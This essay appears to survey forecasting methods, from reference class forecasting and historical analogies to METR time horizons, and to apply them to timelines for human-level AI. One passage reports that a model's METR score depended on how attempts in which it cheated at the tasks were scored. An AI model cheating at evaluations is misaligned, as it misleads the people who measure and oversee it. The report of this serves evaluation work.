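Forecasters can also use the full spread of outcomes across many past cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's most experienced member how long similar teams had taken. He answered that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

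The experienced member had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate. He had taken the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of the project, and the question led him to take the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar projects. So people can have relevant experience and still not use it when they forecast. In a 1994 study that Green and Armstrong describe, researchers asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. People who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they also described how those tasks related to the present one. Those who recalled past tasks were twice as likely as the others to finish by the time they had predicted.

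Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. A planner collects past projects of the same kind, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and places the new project in the distribution of those overruns. In his data, roads cost an average of 20.4% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and railways 44.7% more. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

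The first practical use came in 2004, with a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the planners' initial estimate was £320 million. This consisted of about £255 million in basic costs and an allowance of a quarter for surprises. The record of past rail projects called for a larger allowance, depending on how much risk of an overrun the city would accept:

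```
basic cost                                    £255 million
even chance of an overrun:     add 40%   =    £357 million
one-in-five chance:            add 57%   =    £400 million
```

The method doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong, because the allowance covers burst water mains, lawsuits and everything else that delayed earlier projects, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

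Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 107 major projects and found that the average overrun in Britain fell from 38% to 5%. British projects also stayed within budget more often than the government's target. In the United States, where the method was not widely used, projects stayed within budget less often than that target.

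This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of planners' foresight than it seems. If projects that planners price at £100 million usually cost £138 million, raising every budget by 38% removes the average overrun even if the planners learn nothing. The result does show that the old rate of overruns was still a good guide to the new projects. Critics whom Park cites add that people tend to spend a generous budget because it is there, and that planners may lower their first estimates if they know someone will raise them. One case study of a signalling programme is titled *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation: The inaccuracy of reference class forecasting*.

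Planners can also become too optimistic again at the last step, when they decide whether the new project is riskier or safer than those in the reference class. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this adjustment needs objective evidence. The inquiry was held because Edinburgh's trams had gone badly over budget anyway. In AI forecasting, someone who argues at this step that this time is different may be right, but they need a reason that the people behind past failures couldn't also have given.

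### An hour of training

The best experimental evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent two decades collecting experts' predictions and found that most were poor. In the tournament, his team of volunteers did so well that IARPA dropped the competing teams after two years, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*.

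Tetlock's group randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start with a comparison class, also called a reference class. To forecast whether a particular president will lose office this year, for example, they would first find out how often presidents in a similar position lose office, then consider the details. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years.

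The scores were based on squared errors. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event that happens has an error of 0.4, or 0.16 when squared. A 10% improvement would lower this to 0.144, the score for a forecast of about 62%. That is a small gain on any one question, but it is a very good result for an hour's work, and it persisted over hundreds of questions.

The course also covered updating forecasts and learning from mistakes, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes when explaining their forecasts tended to be more accurate, but this may be because careful people are more likely to mention them. Most questions also had answers within about a year, so they were very different from questions about human-level AI.

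### Churchill Hall and Dean Rusk Hall

In all these tests, people were told to look for comparable cases. Without that instruction, people often use whichever precedent comes to mind. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed how easily the wrong one can come to mind in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He gave students of international relations an invented crisis in which a dictatorship threatens a small democracy and the democracy asks the United States for help.

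Students read one of two versions of a crisis and recommended how America should respond. In the first, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the second, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on what America should do. But students who read the first version, which recalled the Second World War and so the failure to stand up to Hitler at Munich in 1938, recommended a more forceful response. Both groups considered the crisis about equally similar to that war and to Vietnam, so the students apparently didn't notice what had influenced them.

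Calling a slowdown in AI investment a "winter", or a large research programme a "Manhattan Project", may have the same effect on listeners.

People also overlook precedents that would help them. Bearman, Ball and Ormerod note that people in laboratory studies seldom carry a solution over from one problem to a similar one without a hint. In the classic experiments, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding healthy tissue. Some had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but most people saw the connection only after someone told them to use the story. Specialists working in their own field often use analogies without prompting and are less easily misled by surface details.

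### Korea as a guide to Vietnam

Specialists can still go badly wrong, as the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong showed in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to enter the Vietnam War. He concluded that most of the early decisions rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. The most influential analogy was with Korea, where the United States had intervened in 1950 and saved the South. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries divided into a communist north and a non-communist south, and in both the north tried to take over the south.

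In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memorandum listing the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea the United States had United Nations backing, South Korea had a stable government, and the North had sent an army openly across a border. None of this was true of Vietnam, where many of the fighters were southerners. Ball thought the defeat of the French in Vietnam ten years earlier was the better precedent. His colleagues read the memorandum and kept using Korea as their precedent. Khong's explanation is that people who already have a precedent in mind notice new information that fits it and find reasons to discount the rest.

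Some historians suspect that leaders decide first and then pick an analogy to persuade the public. Khong's best answer is that officials also relied on the Korean analogy in private papers, and that it helps explain how they intervened in Vietnam. They increased the bombing slowly because an American advance in Korea had brought China into that war.

Khong chose to study a disaster, so his book can't show how often analogies mislead governments. Ball's memorandum is still unusually good evidence because he wrote it before the outcome, so hindsight bias can't have shaped it. Ball also used history, and his precedent was better because he had asked what made the earlier intervention succeed.

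A precedent can also be too recent. When American officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, they relied only on the safety record of the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to prove anything. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

### Listing likenesses and differences

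Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on avoiding such mistakes and published their method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). A decision-maker first sorts beliefs about the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. The decision-maker then writes down the likenesses and differences between the present and each precedent that comes to mind, ideally before anyone has used that precedent in an argument.

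They also recommended a question they named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the American government on swine flu in 1976. Officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 influenza and were preparing to vaccinate the whole country. Alexander asked what new information would make them change course, and nobody gave him a proper answer. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came.

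Neustadt and May's method is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong searched databases and wrote to more than 800 members of two research mailing lists, but found very few earlier tests of forecasting from analogies. A 1993 marketing study tried one structured way of using analogies to forecast sales during promotions, and for the two products it covered, the forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. Green and Armstrong's own experiment comes closest to a test of Neustadt and May's method, since its experts also listed similarities and differences. But a mechanical rule produced the forecast, whereas Neustadt and May left the conclusion to the decision-maker. Experts who drew their own conclusions after listing analogies were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule and 32% for unaided judgment, so listing analogies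 probably helps somewhat even without the rule.

### When experience is a good teacher

The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between *kind* and *wicked* settings offers a way to decide when the proverb's first half is true. In a kind setting, feedback is quick and clear, and the cases people learn from resemble the ones they will judge. In a wicked setting, feedback is late, missing or misleading. Weather forecasters work in a kind setting because they find out the next day whether it rained. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

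Hogarth's example of a wicked setting is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for feeling patients' tongues and detecting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. Many of them then fell ill because he was carrying typhoid from one tongue to the next on his hands, and every new case made him more confident.

So learning from experience works for the weather forecaster but not for the doctor. Conflict management looks closer to a wicked learning environment, since a mediator rarely learns what would have happened with a different approach. This may be why years of experience didn't help Green and Armstrong's experts.

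Long-range AI forecasting is an extremely wicked setting. Someone who predicted in 2006 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 still doesn't know whether they were right, and can make only a few such predictions in a career. Predictions may also change the outcome, for instance by attracting money. Short-range AI forecasting is a much kinder setting. People who underestimated scores on language-model tests in the 2022 forecasting tournament could learn of their mistake within three years. But they learned how fast test scores rise, which may be a poor guide to when AI will do most human work.

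Reference class forecasting can partly make up for missing feedback. A city official may build one tram line in a lifetime and wait ten years to learn its final cost, but Flyvbjerg's data include the final costs of dozens of lines. This doesn't help with forecasting human-level AI, because there are no completed cases.

History can also mislead people, as it did British investors in 1845 who took the profits of the first railway boom as a guide.

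### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Judging by the number of papers, AI researchers have studied nuclear weapons more than any other precedent. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for governing AI. She found them by searching academic databases and the web for English-language journal articles, preprints and policy reports, then following up their references.

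The works cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Some are close historical studies. One examines the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed, and concludes that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Others use nuclear history mainly to support a proposal, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

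Hatz argues that most of the works comparing AI with nuclear weapons don't depend on a close resemblance, though critics often say the two are too different to compare. Hatz accepts that AI is mostly software, that private companies lead its development, that it has uses throughout the economy, and that inspectors can look for uranium much more easily than for a dangerous program. Some of the works borrow concepts, as when researchers adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to rival AI programmes that could sabotage each other. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, so a similar plan for AI might fail for the same reason. Others use the plan to show that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a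 powerful technology, which makes bold proposals for AI easier to raise.

This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it doesn't make the analogy a reliable basis for forecasts. Hatz counts a nuclear policy as a useful lesson both when it seems likely to work for AI and when differences between the two fields suggest that it won't. By that standard almost any precedent would be useful, including a bad one. Her sample can't show whether the analogy is reliable either, because she included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations from it. Someone who studied the nuclear record and found no lessons in it would have had little reason to write such a paper.

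Several writers acknowledge the limits of their own work. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, and that complex events rarely unfold the same way twice. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, note that it is a single case and that the surviving records may be biased. Hatz suspects that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant precedent may change before researchers finish studying it.

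Some of the lessons are still forecasts that people can check. Ord, for example, argued from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even very tight security would not keep the key ideas of advanced AI from rivals for long. His argument depends on there being people in both cases who know the ideas and have reasons to pass them on, which is something one can look for.

### From tram lines to a new technology

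The experimental results apply best to AI questions that resemble the ones tested. A data centre is a building project, so a company planning one can use reference class forecasting with little change. A dispute between an AI company and a regulator, or a takeover of one AI company by another, is a conflict with a few possible endings, so structured analogies should help about as much as they did for the conflicts listed alongside the telephone company's.

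Historical cases are much less useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do. Flyvbjerg, who otherwise strongly recommends the outside view, says that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. He expects it to work best for projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a city's first tram.

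The planners of the Fifth Generation project allowed ten years and it took eleven, a better record than most of the railway projects Flyvbjerg studied. They could have used a reference class of large state projects to predict delays and costs, but these turned out not to be the main problem. The reference class would not have helped them predict whether ordinary chips would overtake theirs.

Green and Armstrong's best results also came from people who had lived through the closest precedent and knew of at least one other. Nobody has lived through the arrival of human-level AI, but some people worked on both expert systems in the 1980s, which disappointed their backers, and the internet in the 1990s, which recovered from its crash and kept growing. These people are probably the closest AI forecasting has to the group that got 60% of its forecasts right.

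## Should history or direct evidence about AI systems weigh more?

Forecasters who agree that past cases help predict tram costs and strikes disagree about whether to rely on such cases when forecasting AI. Some start from how earlier technologies spread through the economy. Others think that tests of current AI systems have made these precedents mostly irrelevant. An economist and an AI theorist were already debating the question at length in 2008.

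### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the missing reference class

The outside view can lead to a very strange forecast. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out the historical case for one in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it more than 60 times faster again. If machine intelligence brings another jump of that size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

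Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist, also expected enormous change, but he thought a single AI able to improve its own design might outgrow the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson used the same historical record to reply that farming and industry had spread through many competing groups, without any one farm or factory taking over the world. He expected the gains from AI to spread too.

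In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) and later essays, Yudkowsky objected that the outside view works only when the new case is the same kind as the old ones, such as another student finishing a thesis. When the causes are new, the reference class problem lets each side pick the class that suits it. His best argument was that human brains hardly changed between the first farms and the first factories, so we can't learn from those transitions what happens when the thinkers themselves improve.

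Hanson replied that anyone with an exciting invention can declare it exempt from history. He wanted forecasters to use ideas that had already worked in other cases, such as the economics of growth, and he thought nobody had tested Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement.

Both objections are good reasons for the other side to be less confident. Hanson had two transitions to work from, far fewer than the dozens of rail projects behind Flyvbjerg's tram forecast, and Yudkowsky had none.

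In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, complained that people used the phrase "outside view" for counting outcomes in a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting whatever sounds weird. Only the first method has much experimental support, but the shared name makes the others seem well supported too. He suggested that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

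The phrase may remind people to look up the record, which Kahneman's curriculum team forgot to do, but a forecaster can keep that habit and still follow Kokotajlo's advice. The advice matters here because two of the methods on his list, precedent and trend extrapolation, now give very different pictures of AI.

### Normal technology and the electric factory

The leading argument from precedent is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, and companies may soon turn them into products, but people and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that change to be slow however good the models get, especially where mistakes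 are dangerous.

Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half of it around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

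The way older factories worked explains the delay. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners packed machines close to the shaft, often on several floors. When they first electrified, many simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

The big gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. Owners could remove the shafts, arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also put everything on one floor under a lighter roof. But this usually required a new building, while the old one still had years of use left. Engineers also had to learn how to design such a plant, and cheap power from large utilities came only around the time of the First World War.

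Critics of the comparison can point out that an office worker who wants to use a language model already owns the computer, so no building has to wear out first. But the delay David described also happened because people needed time to work out what motors were good for, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on that second cause.

Scott Alexander and members of Kokotajlo's group replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, even in dangerous work. This has some support in medicine, where the American Medical Association found that 66% of doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, though often for paperwork rather than diagnosis.

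A deeper reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could help to reorganise the firm that buys it, which a motor can't do. And if AI companies use AI to improve AI, they can do so at a few sites without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere would then not limit how capable the systems become.

### Has AI spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey showing that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but stressed that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the survey, repeated it in August 2025 and found that about 55% of adults used generative AI and that it took up 5.7% of working hours.

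Less than three years after ChatGPT's release, AI's share of work hours was similar to the share of factory power that electric motors reached 17 years after Edison's power station opened. Hours and horsepower are different measures, but the difference in speed is too large for that to explain. Since then, the number of people using AI has passed a billion, so the claim that people adopt AI slowly looks wrong.

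The claim about productivity has held up better. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". One would expect this from David's history, since factories also had motors long before they gained much from them. But one would also expect it if AI were less useful at work than its users believe, and four years of data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

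Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

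That position is more defensible, and it uses the precedent more narrowly. The history of electrification can help forecast how quickly firms will reorganise, but not whether AI will be able to do a lawyer's job in 2035.

### Cotra's biological anchors

People usually forecast AI capability by trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured curve. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she asked how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and how fast the available computation was growing. To estimate the computation needed, she averaged several guesses based on biology, or "biological anchors", such as the computing capacity of the human brain.

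For growth she used *effective compute*, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. If growth is constant, the waiting time follows from a simple division. The example below assumes that human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020:

```
years = log10(amount needed ÷ amount now) ÷ log10(yearly growth)

growth of 3.6 times a year:    12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 2042
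growth of 10.7 times a year:   12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years, or about 2032
```

The two growth rates are real. Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6, and later data from Epoch AI gave 10.7. (Her own central date was in the 2050s, later than the example gives, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

She was close on spending and on the price of computation, and in effect predicted much of the data-centre boom. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in training methods, which she put at about 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that for human-level AI. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

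Tom Davidson published an updated version in 2023 that accounted for AI helping with AI research and gave a central date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's method was impressively right and her date about twenty years too late. The praise for the method seems fair, since progress did follow effective compute. But human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say how late her date was, and comparing it with what forecasters now expect only checks one forecast against others. So far, only her inputs have been checked against what happened, and the worst of them shows how much a forecast can depend on a single short trend from the wrong task.

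### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability more directly. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, timed on skilled people, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. METR pays specialists to do software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

```
chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

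t = time the task takes a person
h = the model's 50% time horizon
b = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

A model has a one-half chance of completing a task when the time the task takes a person, *t*, equals the model's horizon, *h*. The model is usually several times faster than a person, so one with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. It can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because the tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

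| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The figures for the oldest three come from *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In January 2026, METR (2026) described a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Growth sped up toward the end of that period. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half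 months, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Cotra, who by then worked at METR, extended the curve in January 2026 and guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. She then raised her guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and doubted that anyone would be able to measure it. She had twice been too cautious while extrapolating from a trend, a method that people usually accuse of hype.

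The doubt about measurement was justified. METR had 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had timed people on only five of them, so the plausible range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

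The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the growth rate while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

However, multiplying task length by the same amount may not always increase difficulty equally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024, which makes progress in those years look faster than it was. This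 can't explain why growth was even faster after they had passed that range.

### From test tasks to real work

A bigger problem for the forecaster is that the curve may not describe the work that matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such curves with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies, using the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the strongest models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that the AI in use at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

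If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, but would not overturn it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. That period is short, and the internal tasks may include some that nobody could have finished. But if the gap keeps widening for another year, the popular forecasts based on METR's curve are far too early.

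METR itself has reached a related conclusion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

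There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's last two years. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted.

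Cotra then worked out how much faster the researchers must have become. Progress comes from both better training methods and bigger training runs, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the output, so a speed-up of two to three requires four to nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at a factor of roughly ten, compared with the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report.

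She wrote that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation. In Epoch AI's experiment, models fell far short of a training method invented by humans, which also suggests that people still do the hardest part. Still, no earlier AI boom produced evidence like the doubling.

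### A curve is a short history

Trend extrapolation also relies on history. METR's curve covers seven years of past data, and extending it assumes that whatever drove the trend in those years will continue. Fisher and Severini (2025) mainly criticize this assumption in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that anyone who believes human-level AI is coming soon has to accept that intelligence needn't be biological, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology keeps growing exponentially. They regard these as philosophical commitments that no technical result can settle.

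They have a good example in the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s he generalized the doubling rate of coal production into a law of acceleration for technology and thought, and expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Sceptics who extrapolate do no better. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. It is hard to tell from early data where an S-curve will flatten, and METR gives this as a reason for not fitting one to its own results.

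Fisher and Severini are right about Kurzweil, who extends his curve back to the Big Bang. Their argument is weaker against a forecast for next year, which only needs the trend to continue for two or three more doublings. Some of the dispute is also more empirical than they allow, since anyone can check in December whether a January forecast was too low.

METR's curve is in effect a historical analogy between two very similar cases. In the respects that decide the outcome, language models of 2024 resemble those of 2027 much more than steam-powered factories do, because companies build both generations of models in the same way and improve them with more computing power. This advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, because the causes of the trend have to last longer too. If spending by the five largest buyers of AI computing kept doubling as it did this year, it would reach about a fifth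 of the American economy in three years.

### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

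These dates are close to the one Cotra published in 2020, which Astral Codex Ten considers no longer plausible. Part of the disagreement comes from forecasting different milestones. "Every occupation" is a demanding condition because a single profession that is hard to automate would delay the date. By contrast, AI Futures, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Early this year Kokotajlo moved his median for that from late 2029 to mid-2028.

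Definitions can matter even more than this. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two sound nearly the same. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey.

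The June panel answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic, but its members had seen years of rising test scores and still gave dates two decades away. Either they think test scores are weak evidence about whole occupations, or they are being too cautious, as specialists and superforecasters were about test scores in 2022.

### Starting from a base rate

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence by starting from a base rate drawn from the field's history and adjusting it only for evidence that was not available in 1985. That year is a useful comparison because it fell in the middle of the expert-systems boom, when human-level AI was still at least four decades away. The base rate already includes years like 1985, so evidence that a forecaster could have cited then is no reason to depart from it now.

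A forecaster can start with the chance that AI reaches the institute's milestone in the next twenty years. Laplace's rule, applied to the seventy years since 1956, gives 22%. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. The chance that systems which keep improving with more computing power and can finish day-long tasks would exist by now is, say, 90% if the milestone is that close and 30% if it isn't, so the factor for this evidence is 3. The other factors are guesses of the same kind.

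| Evidence in 2026 | Available in 1985? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and investors are excited | Yes | 1 |
| Governments spend because they fear a rival | Yes | 1 |
| AI does badly at open-ended work | Yes | 1 |
| AI improves with more computing power and finishes day-long tasks | No | 3 |
| AI speeds up research at a leading AI company | No | 1.5 |
| Spending on computing power can't keep doubling for long | No | 0.8 |

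The rule excludes some unfavorable evidence as well as some favorable evidence. For example, AI's weakness at open-ended work was at least as obvious in 1985, so the base rate already reflects it. Improvement with computing power and success at long tasks share a row because they have much the same cause, and giving each its own factor would count that cause twice. The limit on spending lowers the estimate because AI programs in 1985 ran on cheap machines and had decades of faster chips ahead of them.

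```
starting odds:    20 to 71, or 0.28
adjusted odds:    0.28 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.01
chance:           1.01 ÷ 2.01 = 50%
```

Someone who distrusts the redacted report and thinks test tasks are very unlike real work might choose 1.5, 1.2 and 0.7, and get 26%. Someone who finds both kinds of evidence compelling might choose 6, 3 and 0.9, and get 82%. Changing the history affects the result less. If the count starts with Babbage in 1837, the base rate is about 10%, and the factors in the table raise it to 29% instead of 50%.

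Direct evidence should therefore weigh more for this question, though choosing between reasonable base rates still changes the answer by about 20 percentage points. The middle result is close to the June panel's, but that is mild reassurance at best because the factors are guesses.

METR's curve is the better starting point for forecasting next year's test scores, because its causes are still operating. For forecasting AI's effect on productivity, it is better to start from electrification, which had a delay of about forty years, and to compare today with 1899. People seem to have taken up AI faster than they took up electricity, and fewer of them seem to need a new building to use it, which are good reasons to expect a delay much shorter than forty years. The productivity figures look about the same as they did then, so they are not a reason to shorten the estimate further.
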